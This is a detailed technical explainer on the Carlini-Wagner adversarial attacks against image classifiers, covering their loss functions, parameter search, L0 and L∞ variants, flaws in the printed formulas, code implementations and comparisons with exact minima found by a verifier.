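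### How the candidates performed

Carlini and Wagner tested each function on 1,000 MNIST instances with each of three methods of keeping pixel values valid. With random targets and the method they eventually chose, the logit difference f₆ and cross-entropy f₁ both succeeded every time, with average distortions of 3.47 and 4.35 respectively. The probability difference f₂ succeeded on only 44% of instances.

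These averages appear to be squared distances. For the finished attack on MNIST with random targets, the paper later reports an average L2 distance of 1.76, which is close to 1.86, the square root of 3.47. The averages here should not be compared directly with the paper's later results. If they are squared, the changes needed with cross-entropy were only about 12% longer than those needed with the logit difference, not 25%.

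The earlier version of the paper reports the same kind of comparison for untargeted attacks, also on 1,000 instances. The table gives the average distortion and the success rate:

| Function | Tanh substitution | Clipped descent | Projected descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁, cross-entropy | 2.03 (100%) | 1.71 (100%) | 1.75 (100%) |
| f₂, probability difference | 1.34 (78%) | 1.18 (79%) | 1.14 (79%) |
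| f₃, smooth version of f₂ | 1.33 (53%) | 1.23 (54%) | 1.25 (54%) |
| f₄, probability threshold | 1.58 (73%) | 1.40 (74%) | 1.43 (74%) |
| f₅, log-probability | 1.11 (100%) | 1.18 (100%) | 1.22 (100%) |
| f₆, logit difference | 1.11 (100%) | 1.16 (100%) | 1.27 (100%) |
| f₇, smooth version of f₆ | 1.13 (100%) | 1.18 (100%) | 1.14 (100%) |

The three functions based on plain probabilities failed on between a fifth and a half of the instances. Cross-entropy always succeeded but made the largest changes. Carlini and Wagner describe a threefold difference in quality between the best and worst functions, although the averages in this table differ by less than a factor of two.

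With the tanh substitution, the log-probability f₅ did as well as the logit difference, even though f₅ uses the softmax output. Using logits instead of probabilities therefore does not explain the results. The slopes of the functions explain more of them.

### Why the slope of the function matters

Suppose that only the original class and the target matter, and let g be the gap between their logits. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, so g shrinks at a fairly steady rate. The softmax, however, is far from linear. The following table uses the untargeted definitions and gives the rate at which each function falls per unit of gap closed:

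| Gap g | f₆, logit difference | f₅, log-probability | f₁, cross-entropy | f₂, probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000017 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.0018 |
| just above 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the network is very confident in the original class, f₁ and f₂ are almost flat. Narrowing the gap from 14 to 13 hardly changes the probabilities, even though it is progress towards the target. The slopes of f₆ and f₅ are large at the start and change by at most a factor of two on the way to the boundary.

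Carlini and Wagner measured this effect for f₁. Its gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, an increase by a factor of about 500,000.

No single c suits a function like this. The distance term pulls the image back towards the original, and c times the gradient of f has to overcome that pull. If the gradient starts at one millionth, c has to be very large for the image to move far enough. Near the boundary, where the gradient is half a million times larger, the same c makes the distance term negligible, so the attack moves in whatever direction reduces f fastest, regardless of how much distance that adds. A c suited to the boundary would leave the image almost where it started. With the logit difference as f, a single c can work along the whole path.

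Cross-entropy in the untargeted form also falls without limit as the original class's probability approaches zero, so the attack can keep lowering the loss by changing the input even after it has succeeded. Carlini and Wagner say that this leads gradient descent to adversarial examples that are very strong but very distant from the original input.

The slopes do not explain all the results in the table, where f₁ and f₂ are both nearly flat at the start but only f₁ succeeded on every instance. The argument also does not apply to the usual targeted cross-entropy loss, −log Fₜ, which L-BFGS used. With two classes, this loss has the same slope as f₅, which starts near 1 and falls to 0.5 at the boundary. The measurements from 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻¹ fit the cross-entropy of the original class much better. They are good evidence that a penalty should not start out flat, but weaker evidence against targeted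 cross-entropy.

Rounding can make a nearly flat function completely flat. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 is stored as exactly 1. With two classes, this happens once the logit gap exceeds about 17. If the program then calculates 1 − Fₛ by subtraction, both the result and its gradient are zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies such errors in cross-entropy gradients separately for targeted and untargeted attacks, before and after they succeed.

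The released code needs the logits, so users must supply a prediction function without the softmax, according to the instructions in *nn robust attacks*. To catch mistakes, Carlini's solver stops with an error if all the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, unless the user has explicitly overridden this check.

### Choosing c

In the two-feature example, any c of at least 0.2 gives the right minimum, but gradient descent may not find it if c is too large. Suppose that plain gradient descent starts at δ = 0 with a step size of 0.01, and ignore the limits on pixel values. With c = 0.2, the first step moves the image by (0.006, 0.002), and later steps gradually approach the minimum at (0.3, 0.1). With c = 1,000, the first step is (30, 10), a hundred times too far. From there f is zero, and the distance term shrinks the change by 2% per step until the image crosses back over the boundary.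 The penalty then pushes it far past the boundary again.

Even this matters little in the example. The network is linear, so the image moves out and back along the same line, and it comes within 2% of (0.3, 0.1) before it crosses the boundary. An attacker who keeps the smallest successful change will have almost the right answer.

A large c causes more trouble in a real network than in the example, because the direction in which f falls fastest changes from place to place. With a large c, the attack first follows the direction that reduces f fastest at the original image, before the distance term has any influence. When the distance term later pulls the image back, the image may reach a part of the boundary where no small change gives a closer adversarial example, even though a much closer one exists elsewhere.

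Carlini and Wagner tested the effect of c in the earlier version of their paper, using f₂ and values from 0.01 to 1,000,000. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 1. Between 1 and 100, the value made little difference, and above 100 the attack found larger changes. From about 1,000 upwards, the distance stayed constant.

Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that succeeds. In the same test, the distance of the adversarial example found with that value was within 5% of the smallest distance found with any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. The rule works well on average but occasionally misses a noticeably closer example.

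The attack finds this value by binary search. It keeps one value of c that is too small and one that succeeds, and repeatedly tries the midpoint. In the two-feature example, a search between 0 and 1 would first try 0.5 and then 0.25, which both succeed. It would then try 0.125 and 0.1875, which fail, and 0.21875, which succeeds, so the search closes in on 0.2. Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds when they compared the functions. Halving the range 20 times narrows it by a factor of about a million.

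The solver in *l0_attack.py* uses a cruder search. It starts c at 0.001 and doubles it until the attack succeeds. In the example it would stop at 0.256, which is larger than necessary but gives the same minimum.

### Keeping pixel values valid

The attack must also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, which gradient descent does not do by itself. The L-BFGS routine has these limits built in, but Carlini and Wagner wanted to be able to use optimisers that do not, so they compared three methods of enforcing them.

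Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary step and then clips each value back into the valid range. This can work poorly with momentum, where each step also depends on earlier ones, because clipping changes the image without updating the optimiser's record of previous steps.

Clipped gradient descent lets x + δ leave the valid range but clips it before computing f. If a value rises to 1.3, the network receives 1. A small change to the 1.3 doesn't change the network's input, so the derivative of f with respect to that value is zero, even if lowering the value to 0.9 would help.

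The third method, which Carlini and Wagner chose, is a change of variables. The attack adjusts a new variable w, which can take any value, and computes each pixel from it:

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives a mid-grey pixel of 0.5, a w of 1 gives 0.88 and a w of 3 gives 0.998. The attack can therefore change w freely without producing an invalid image.

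A pixel p changes at a rate of 2p(1 − p) as w increases. This rate is 0.5 at mid-grey and approaches zero near black and white, so very dark and very bright pixels respond slowly. The rate falls gradually, without the abrupt drop to zero that clipping causes.

A pixel of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, which is awkward for MNIST, where most of an image is pure black. Carlini's code slightly shrinks the range of pixel values before converting an image to w, so black pixels start at a finite w. The rate at which they change with w is then about 0.0000005, a millionth of the rate for mid-grey.

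The choice of function mattered more than the method of enforcing the limits, and the experiments do not show that the tanh substitution is essential. In the published comparison, projection did about as well as tanh with the best functions. In the earlier untargeted comparison, projection gave 14% more distortion than tanh with f₆, but only 1% more with f₇.

### The optimiser, restarts and running time

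Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each value to the recent size of its gradients. All three found equally good solutions, but Adam found them nearly ten times faster. Its adaptive steps can also partly make up for the tiny gradients that the tanh substitution produces for black pixels.

Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 Adam steps for each value of c, although Adam reached 95% of the optimum within the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time. Twenty rounds of binary search over c therefore take 200,000 steps from a single starting point.

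Gradient descent can still settle in a local minimum, a point that is better than its surroundings but not the best overall. To reduce this risk, the attack can start from several random points, drawn uniformly from a ball around the original image whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In the earlier version of the paper, using several starting points reduced the average distortion by 12%, which suggests that a single run often fails to find the smallest change.

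Carlini and Wagner report that none of their attacks took more than a few minutes per image, and a parallel version of the L2 attack could process hundreds of images at once on a GPU. That is fast enough for an attacker or for testing a finished network, but *adversarial training*, which adds attacked images to the training data, needs new adversarial examples throughout training. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) calls the L2 attack impractical for this purpose because it needs too many iterations.

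Software libraries often use much smaller defaults. The version in Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, a library for testing classifiers, runs five rounds of search with at most 1,000 steps each. The total is at most 5,000 steps, a fortieth of the number in the paper's comparison. Two results labeled "Carlini-Wagner L2" may therefore reflect very different amounts of searching.

Carlini later judged the attack too complicated. He recalls that Adam with its 10,000 iterations, the 20 rounds of search and the tanh substitution each improved the attack by something like 5%, but made it slow and hard to understand. He now thinks plain gradient descent would have been good enough. His figure is an informal recollection, but it is consistent with the small differences between tanh and projection. Most of the attack's strength seems to come from gradient descent on a well-chosen penalty.

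### Rounding to whole intensity levels

Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while the attack treats it as continuous. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem and then round each value to the nearest of the 256 levels.

Rounding had little effect on earlier attacks. JSMA sets pixels to 0 or 255, which are already whole numbers. Fast gradient sign with ε = 0.1 moves each value by about 25 levels, so a rounding error of at most half a level rarely matters.

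The L2 attack makes much smaller changes and stops almost exactly at the decision boundary, so rounding can undo its success. Its average change on ImageNet with random targets has an L2 length of 0.96. If the attack spread this change evenly over all 268,203 values of an Inception image, each value would move by about 0.0019. Half a level is 0.0020, so rounding would remove the change if the image's values started at whole levels. A successful attack on a stored image therefore has to concentrate its change enough that rounding doesn't remove it.

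If rounding weakens an adversarial example too much, the attack can repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. Carlini and Wagner count a success only if the rounded image still produces the target class, so their success rates apply to images that a computer can store.

### The final formula and the confidence margin

The complete attack searches for the w that solves

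minimise ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1)),

where

f(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ).

The new parameter κ is the confidence margin. This f stops falling once the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by κ, which makes the target at least exp(κ) times as probable as any other class, or about 148 times for κ = 5. With κ = 0, f is the same as f₆ and stops falling as soon as the target's logit equals the largest of the others.

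A tie does not guarantee the intended label, so an attack with κ = 0 has to go slightly past the boundary. Carlini's solver requires a fixed lead of 0.01, which changes the solution in the two-feature example from (0.3, 0.1) to (0.303, 0.101).

A larger margin κ requires a larger change to the input. In the same example, the attack has to close a gap of 1 + κ instead of 1, so both the change and the smallest sufficient c grow by a factor of 1 + κ. With κ = 1, the change is (0.6, 0.2), twice as long as before, and the target's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.73. The search for c must also check that the target's lead reaches κ, because the target class can win by less. With κ = 1 and c = 0.3, for example, the minimum is (0.45, 0.15), which produces the target class with a lead of 0.5 instead of the required 1.

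Carlini and Wagner use κ = 0 to find the smallest change. A larger κ is useful when an adversarial example has to transfer to another model. Because κ is measured in logits, its values can't always be compared across networks. If two networks are identical except that the first's logits are ten times as large, a lead of 5 on the first corresponds to a lead of 0.5 on the second.

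## The Carlini-Wagner attacks for pixel count and largest change

The L2 attack follows the gradient of its distance to make the change smaller. L0 has no useful gradient, and the gradient of L∞ leads to poor results, so Carlini and Wagner built two further attacks that reduce these distances indirectly. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly on fewer and fewer pixels. The L∞ attack penalises every change above a threshold and gradually lowers the threshold.

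### Why gradient descent cannot minimise L0

L0 counts the changed pixels and ignores how much each one changed, so shrinking a change does not lower the count until the change reaches exactly zero. The derivative of L0 is therefore zero for any changed pixel and undefined for any unchanged pixel. If L0 replaced the squared L2 distance in the attack's formula, the only gradient would come from the penalty f, and nothing would keep the number of changed pixels down.

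There are too many sets of pixels for an attacker to test each one. An MNIST image has about 16 billion sets of four pixels, and each set would need its own search for the right pixel values.

### Eliminating pixels one at a time

The L0 attack keeps a set of pixels that it may change, which at first contains the whole image. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels in the set.
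2. Estimate how much each pixel's change contributes to reaching the target class.
3. Freeze the pixel that contributes least. It goes back to its original value, and later rounds cannot change it.

The rounds continue until the L2 attack fails. The attack then returns the last adversarial example it found.

To estimate each pixel's contribution, the attack computes g, the gradient of f at the adversarial example. The entry gᵢ is the rate at which f changes as pixel i gets brighter, and δᵢ is how much the attack has changed that pixel. The product gᵢδᵢ is an estimate of how much of the fall in f came from pixel i.

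In the two-feature example, the L2 attack finds the change (0.3, 0.1). Each unit of change in the first value closes the gap between the logits by 3, so its change of 0.3 contributes 0.9. The second value's rate is 1, so its change of 0.1 contributes 0.1. The attack resets the second value to its original level and freezes it there because it contributes less, then runs again on the first value alone. Closing the whole gap now takes a change of 1/3 in the first value. The L0 distance falls from 2 to 1, while the L2 distance rises from 0.316 to 0.333. Freezing the first value as well would leave nothing to change, so the attack ends with the change (1/3, 0).

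### The printed rule and the released code

The paper states the rule for choosing which pixel to freeze as i = arg minᵢ gᵢ · δᵢ, the pixel with the smallest product. Taken literally, this rule picks the wrong pixel. Raising either value in the example lowers f, so the gradient is (−3, −1) and the products are −0.9 and −0.1. Because −0.9 is smaller, the rule would freeze the first value, which contributes most. The second value would then have to move by 1, its entire range. On a real image, the rule would freeze the most effective pixels first and the attack would soon fail. Carlini and Wagner clearly meant to freeze the least effective pixels, because they describe the frozen pixels as ones that "don't have much effect on the classifier output".

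The formula also fails when the confidence margin is zero, because f is flat once the target class is ahead. The gradient of f at a successful example is then zero, and so is every product. The rule works only with the gradient of the logit difference before the formula cuts that difference off at zero.

Carlini's released code multiplies the absolute change by the absolute gradient and freezes the pixels with the lowest scores, which avoids the sign error. However, it uses the gradient of the L2 attack's whole objective, including the distance term, and computes it just after the target class has gained the required lead. By then f has normally reached zero, so the gradient comes only from the distance term and is proportional to the pixel's own change. The score is then roughly the square of the change, multiplied by the rate at which the pixel responds to the tanh variable w.

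This is close to choosing the pixel with the smallest change, a rule that the paper rejects. According to a footnote, that rule is simpler but gives an L0 distance 1.5 times as high. It is unclear whether the published results came from the released version of the code.

The two rules agree if the L2 attack finds its exact minimum and no pixel is fully black or white. At such a minimum, the gradients of the distance term and of f balance at each pixel, so each change is proportional to the gradient of f at that pixel, and the product of change and gradient is proportional to the square of the change. In the two-feature example, the squared changes are 0.09 and 0.01, in the same ratio as the contributions of 0.9 and 0.1. The rules can differ when a pixel is already fully black or white, or when gradient descent stops early. This happens in the released code, which by default accepts the first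 successful image in each round.

### Growing a set and shrinking a set

JSMA adds pixels to the set it will change, while the L0 attack starts with a full set and removes pixels from it. JSMA chooses its first pixels using derivatives at the original image, before the other pixels have been chosen. The L0 attack always evaluates pixels at an image that the network already misclassifies, with all the changes in place. It can also give a pixel any intensity, while the standard JSMA sets every chosen pixel to its limit.

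Like JSMA, the L0 attack is greedy, and it never unfreezes a pixel. Carlini and Wagner therefore describe its final set of pixels as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)". A set is minimal if removing any one of its pixels would make the attack fail, and minimum if no smaller set works.

Even the weaker property isn't guaranteed, because the attack stops after failing without the one pixel it ranked least useful and doesn't try removing any of the others. In a variation on the two-feature example, the gap is 0.9, the first value starts at 0.8 and the second starts at 0. The first can rise by only 0.2, so the smallest L2 change is (0.2, 0.3), with contributions of 0.6 and 0.3. The attack freezes the second value, fails to close the gap with the first alone, and returns a change to both. But the second value could have closed the gap alone by moving 0.9. Freezing the value with the smallest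 change would have found this solution, although that rule did worse on average in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

As a further approximation to save time, the released code can freeze several pixels in one round, up to about 0.3 times the square root of the number of pixels currently changed. The limit is nine pixels when all 784 in an MNIST image have changed, and three when 100 have. The code stops adding pixels to the group sooner if it reaches one with a score above 0.01. If the L2 attack then fails, the code returns the previous solution without trying to freeze only part of the group.

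For colour images, the code freezes a pixel's three channels together. It sums their changes before taking the absolute value, so opposite changes cancel. A pixel whose red value rises by 0.2 and whose blue value falls by 0.2 gets a score of zero, so the attack freezes it among the first, even if both changes matter. A setting that treats each channel separately avoids this problem and counts L0 as JSMA does, but the comments in the code advise against it.

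### Doubling c and reusing solutions

Each round of the L0 attack needs a value for c, the weight on reaching the target. Carlini and Wagner start with a very low value, such as 0.0001, and double it each time the L2 attack fails, until the attack succeeds or c passes a fixed limit, such as 10¹⁰. They do this because a full binary search in every round would be slow. With these example values, a round tries at most 47 values of c. The chosen value can be up to twice the smallest one that works.

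The released code stops when c reaches 2 million, after trying at most 31 values. It also carries c over from one round to the next. This makes sense because the remaining pixels have to change more once others are frozen, which usually requires a larger c. In the two-feature example, the smallest sufficient c rises from 0.2 to about 0.222 once the second value is frozen, so the 0.256 that the code reaches in the first round still works in the second. The last round can be slow because the code confirms a failure only by trying every remaining value of c up to the limit, with up to 1,000 gradient descent steps for each.

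The attack also saves time with a *warm start*, beginning each round from the previous round's solution instead of the original image. In the example, the second round starts from (0.3, 0), which already closes 0.9 of the gap. Carlini and Wagner say that warm starts greatly reduce the gradient descent needed in each round, because freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution very little. In the released code, a round succeeds immediately if the network still outputs the target class after the frozen pixels return to their original values.

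### Why penalising the largest change fails

L∞ does have a gradient at most points, but it depends on only one entry of δ. Carlini and Wagner first tried the obvious formula,

minimise c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞,

and got very poor results. The distance term acts only on the pixel with the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, the second can increase without any immediate cost, even though it is almost as large. Once it overtakes the first, the penalty moves to the second pixel and the first is free to grow again.

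The two-feature example shows this back-and-forth movement when c = 0.3, the step size is 0.1 and the current change is (0.20, 0.19). The penalty acts only on the first value because it is larger, so one step of gradient descent gives (0.19, 0.22). The gap between the logits is still 0.21, but the largest change has risen. The penalty now acts only on the second value, and the next step gives (0.28, 0.15). The largest change is now above 0.25, the minimum needed to reach the boundary, yet the target class is still slightly behind. Smaller steps reduce the swings but don't remove them. In a real image, the largest change can shift among thousands of pixels.

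### Lowering a threshold

The remedy is to penalise all the large changes at once. Carlini and Wagner choose a threshold τ and solve

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ (δᵢ − τ)⁺,

where (e)⁺ again means the larger of e and 0. Changes below τ cost nothing, and every change above it adds to the penalty by the amount of the excess. With τ = 0.45, for instance, the penalty reduces changes of 0.5 and 0.499 together, whichever is larger.

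The threshold τ starts at 1, which allows any valid change. After each round, the attack checks whether all the changes are below τ. If they are, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs again. Otherwise it stops. Each round starts from the previous solution and finds c by doubling, as in the L0 attack.

In the two-feature example, suppose that the first round finds (0.3, 0.1). This solution remains valid as τ falls from 1 to 0.314. At the next threshold, 0.282, the first value is too large, so it must fall and the second must rise to at least 0.153. At 0.254, a change of about (0.254, 0.237) still reaches the boundary. At 0.229, changing both features by the full threshold closes only 0.915 of the gap, so gradient descent stops short of the target while c is below 1/3. When doubling takes c past 1/3, reaching the target outweighs the penalty and the first value rises above τ, so the attack ends.

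The final L∞ distance is 0.254, compared with the true minimum of 0.25. The error comes from lowering τ in steps of 10%. Even if every round found a solution whenever one existed, the result could be up to about 11% above the minimum. Smaller steps would reduce this error but require more rounds.

### The missing absolute value

The printed penalty uses δᵢ instead of |δᵢ|, a mistake similar to the one in the L0 rule. A pixel that gets darker by 0.8 has δᵢ = −0.8, so its penalty is zero at every threshold. The printed stopping test also omits the absolute value. If implemented as printed, the attack could darken pixels by any amount while τ kept falling, and it would report success at a threshold far below the largest actual change.

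Several implementations restore the absolute value that the paper's formula omits. The L∞ code for *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, 2017), adapted from Carlini and Wagner's released code, uses the absolute change in its penalty. So do *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_linf* (Villalba, 2020) and *attack_cw.py*, which is based on the same released code. The omission therefore looks like an error in the formula rather than a feature of the attack.

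Villalba's code and *attack_cw.py* both lower τ to the largest change found before multiplying it by 0.9. In the two-feature example, this takes τ directly from 1 to 0.27. The next threshold, 0.243, is too low, so the search ends at about 0.27 after three rounds, instead of at 0.254 after 15. Both programs also stop once τ is no greater than 1/256, about one intensity level in a stored image.

Villalba's code departs more seriously from the published procedure. By default, it counts a round as successful as soon as f is close to zero, even if some changes are still above τ. Since each round starts near the previous adversarial example, f may already be close to zero at the start, which leaves the penalty little or no time to shrink those changes. The program can then keep lowering τ without reducing the largest change.

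Tramèr removed the threshold search. His version keeps τ at a chosen limit, 0.3 by default, and increases c tenfold after an unsuccessful attempt. The evaluation script then clips any change that still exceeds the limit. This turns a minimal-distortion attack into a fixed-budget attack. *attack_cw.py* also starts its search for c with tenfold increases, but switches to binary search after the first success. It restarts from the original image for each new value of c, and uses warm starts only for threshold rounds with the same c.

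### Running times

Carlini and Wagner give approximate comparisons of speed rather than exact running times, because they considered an unfair comparison worse than none. Some of the earlier attacks in their comparison ran in parallel and others did not. Running their L2 attack in parallel made it 10 to 100 times faster, but they did not write parallel versions of their L0 and L∞ attacks.

With warm starts, the L∞ attack takes about as long as the L2 attack from a single starting point. The same is true of the L0 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it is substantially slower on ImageNet, partly because there are more pixels to eliminate. If every pixel starts out changed and each round freezes as many as the released code allows, freezing a whole MNIST image takes roughly 150 rounds. An Inception image has 89,401 pixels and would take about 1,900 rounds, each of which runs a much larger network.

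The L0 attack is 2 to 10 times slower than Carlini and Wagner's optimised version of JSMA, but much faster than the unoptimised version. The L2 and L∞ attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks for the same distances, but only 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign. No attack takes more than a few minutes per image, so these differences matter mainly when testing a network on thousands of images. They matter most with the L0 attack, because Carlini's released program runs it on one image at a time.

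## How close the attacks come to the smallest perturbation

On undefended networks, Carlini and Wagner's three attacks needed smaller changes than the best earlier attacks in nearly every test, and the advantage was most consistent for L0. However, comparing attacks cannot show how far the better one is from the true minimum. Later researchers calculated exact minima for one very small network, using a program that proves statements about networks. For larger networks, researchers can usually only compare attacks with each other.

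### The 2016 comparison

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images. For ImageNet, they used 1,000 images that Inception v3 classified correctly. Their MNIST network was 99.5% accurate. Their CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate, when the best networks at the time reached 95%, because they copied its design and training from the work on defensive distillation.

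Carlini and Wagner report the average perturbation size for random, easiest and hardest targets. For ImageNet, they estimated the easiest and hardest targets from 100 random classes, although their table labels these columns "untargeted" and "least likely". They counted an attack as successful no matter how large its perturbation was, and averaged only the successful attacks. For the fast gradient sign method and its iterative form, they searched for the smallest ε at which each attack succeeded.

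The CIFAR-10 averages for the easiest target are about a fifth too low for every attack, because the network misclassifies 20% of the images from the start, and reaching the easiest target requires no change to those images.

### Pixel counts

The table gives the average L0 distance for each type of target.

| Attack | MNIST, easiest | MNIST, random | MNIST, hardest | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, hardest |
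|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA-F | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |
| JSMA-Z | 20 | 56 | 180 | 20 | 58 | 150 |

Every attack succeeded on every image, except that JSMA-Z reached the hardest MNIST target only 98% of the time. With random targets on MNIST, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed 16 pixels, or 2% of the image, about a third as many as either version of JSMA.

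The gap is wider on CIFAR-10, but part of it could come from counting channels for JSMA and whole pixels for the new attack. Carlini and Wagner write that they evaluated both ways, but their table gives only one figure per attack, with no indication of which count it uses. Even if the new attack's figure of 13 counts whole pixels with all three channels altered, the total is 39 channel values, still fewer than the 58 and 110 for JSMA.

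On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack always succeeded. It changed an average of 48 pixels for the easiest target class, 410 for a random one and 5,200 for the hardest, or 0.05%, 0.46% and 5.8% of the image. They recorded JSMA as failing on every image because its search over pairs of pixels required too much computation to run, so the comparison reflects computation more than the number of pixels JSMA would need. Their claim that theirs is the first published attack to cause targeted misclassification on ImageNet can only be true among L0 attacks, because the iterative gradient sign method reached random targets 99% of the time in their own tests.

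### Euclidean distance and largest change

DeepFool was the only other L2 attack in the comparison. It is untargeted, so the fair comparison is with the Carlini-Wagner attack's result for the easiest target. The average distance was 1.36 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 2.11 for DeepFool on MNIST, 0.17 and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 and 0.91 on ImageNet. DeepFool needs much less computation because it searches once, while finding the easiest target requires a separate search for every target.

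Carlini and Wagner say their L0 and L2 attacks produce 2 to 10 times less distortion than the best earlier attacks. The range in their tables is somewhat narrower, from 1.6 times less than DeepFool on MNIST to about 6 times less than the better version of JSMA. A factor of 10 appears only against JSMA-F on the hardest CIFAR-10 targets, where JSMA-Z did better than JSMA-F.

With random targets, the L2 attack needed an average distance of 1.76 on MNIST, 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet. Images in the three datasets have very different numbers of input values. If the changes were spread evenly over every value in an image, they would be about 0.06 per value on MNIST, 0.006 on CIFAR-10 and 0.002 on ImageNet.

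The L∞ results are much closer. Percentages in the next table give the success rate where it was below 100%.

| Dataset and target | Carlini-Wagner L∞ | Iterative gradient sign | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| MNIST, random | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.26 (42%) |
| MNIST, hardest | 0.23 | 0.26 | never succeeded |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 0.0092 | 0.0078 | 0.015 (99%) |
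| CIFAR-10, random | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.029 (51%) |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.34 (1%) |
| ImageNet, easiest | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet, random | 0.006 | 0.01 (99%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| ImageNet, hardest | 0.01 | 0.03 (98%) | never succeeded |

The paper's abstract describes the new attacks as "never worse" than earlier ones. The table contains one exception, the easiest CIFAR-10 target, where iterative gradient sign needed a change of 0.0078 and the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 0.0092. The difference is only about a third of one intensity level in a stored image. In the other MNIST and CIFAR-10 comparisons, the Carlini-Wagner attack's changes were 7% to 17% smaller. All three attacks tie on the easiest ImageNet target, at about one intensity level, the smallest change a stored image can have.

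Carlini and Wagner also claim that they can give an ImageNet image any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. That changes a value by one level, or 0.0039. Their average perturbations are larger, at 0.006 for random targets and 0.01 for the hardest, so the claim cannot be true of every image and label.

### Digits drawn on blank images

A targeted attack can start from any image, even a blank one. Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA on a blank image, targeting each digit in turn, and reported that people could clearly recognise the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their three attacks, starting once from an all-black image and once from an all-white one, and none of their results looked like the target digit. The attacks didn't need to change the black image to target 1 or the white image to target 8, because the network already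 classified them as those digits.

Much smaller, shapeless changes were enough to make the network that Carlini and Wagner attacked classify an image as a 2, although the recognisable digits in the earlier images had suggested that the changes needed to resemble one. The strokes in those earlier images probably appeared because JSMA adds fully saturated pixels and never removes them. The comparison is informal, since the two teams used different networks and judged the images by eye, but a single shapeless image classified as a 2 is enough to show that a recognisable shape is not necessary.

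On MNIST, JSMA-F changed 45 pixels where another attack needed only 16, so the 45 did not measure the network's robustness. Both figures are upper bounds on the smallest number of pixels that must be changed, and the 2016 comparison does not establish a lower bound.

### Exact minima from a verifier

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured the gap between attack perturbations and the smallest possible ones on a small network. They used Reluplex, a verifier for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Because such a network is piecewise linear, the verifier can represent it as a set of linear equations plus a condition for each ReLU. It then either finds an image within a distance δ of the original that produces the target class or proves that none exists.

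Repeating this for different values of δ gives the minimum. The search starts with zero as the lower limit and the distance of an adversarial example from the Carlini-Wagner attack as the upper limit. Each step tests the midpoint. If an adversarial example exists within that distance, the upper limit drops to the example's distance. Otherwise, the lower limit rises to the midpoint. The search stops when the limits are less than 0.001 apart. In the two-feature example, where the L∞ attack stopped at 0.254, at most eight tests would locate the true minimum of 0.25 with this precision.

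Reluplex was built for L∞, but Carlini and colleagues extended it to L1, the sum of the absolute changes. They wrote each absolute value as |x| = ReLU(2x) − x. For x = 3 this gives 6 − 3 = 3, and for x = −3 it gives 0 + 3 = 3. This adds a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels, which slows the verifier.

Speed is the main obstacle, because the verification problem is NP-complete and no known method solves it efficiently in every case. At the time, verifiers could handle only a few hundred neurons. The network in this experiment had three layers of 24 neurons and classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. The researchers chose ten images and tried all nine wrong targets for each, which made 90 runs per network and distance metric. They repeated the runs on a second, adversarially trained copy of the network. Many runs timed out, and the table covers only those that finished.

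| Network and distance | Runs finished | Carlini-Wagner average | Exact minimum average | Average improvement per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The attack therefore came within about 12% of the minimum on average, excluding the ordinary network under L1, where only six runs finished. In many cases, though, the exact minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's change. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, it was 21% to 47% smaller, depending on the target.

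Carlini and colleagues found that, in the worst cases, gradient descent started by moving away from the closest adversarial example and ended in a local minimum. When they first moved the image a small step towards that example, gradient descent found it. Small random steps did not help much, which suggests that restarting from random points is not enough to find the smallest perturbation.

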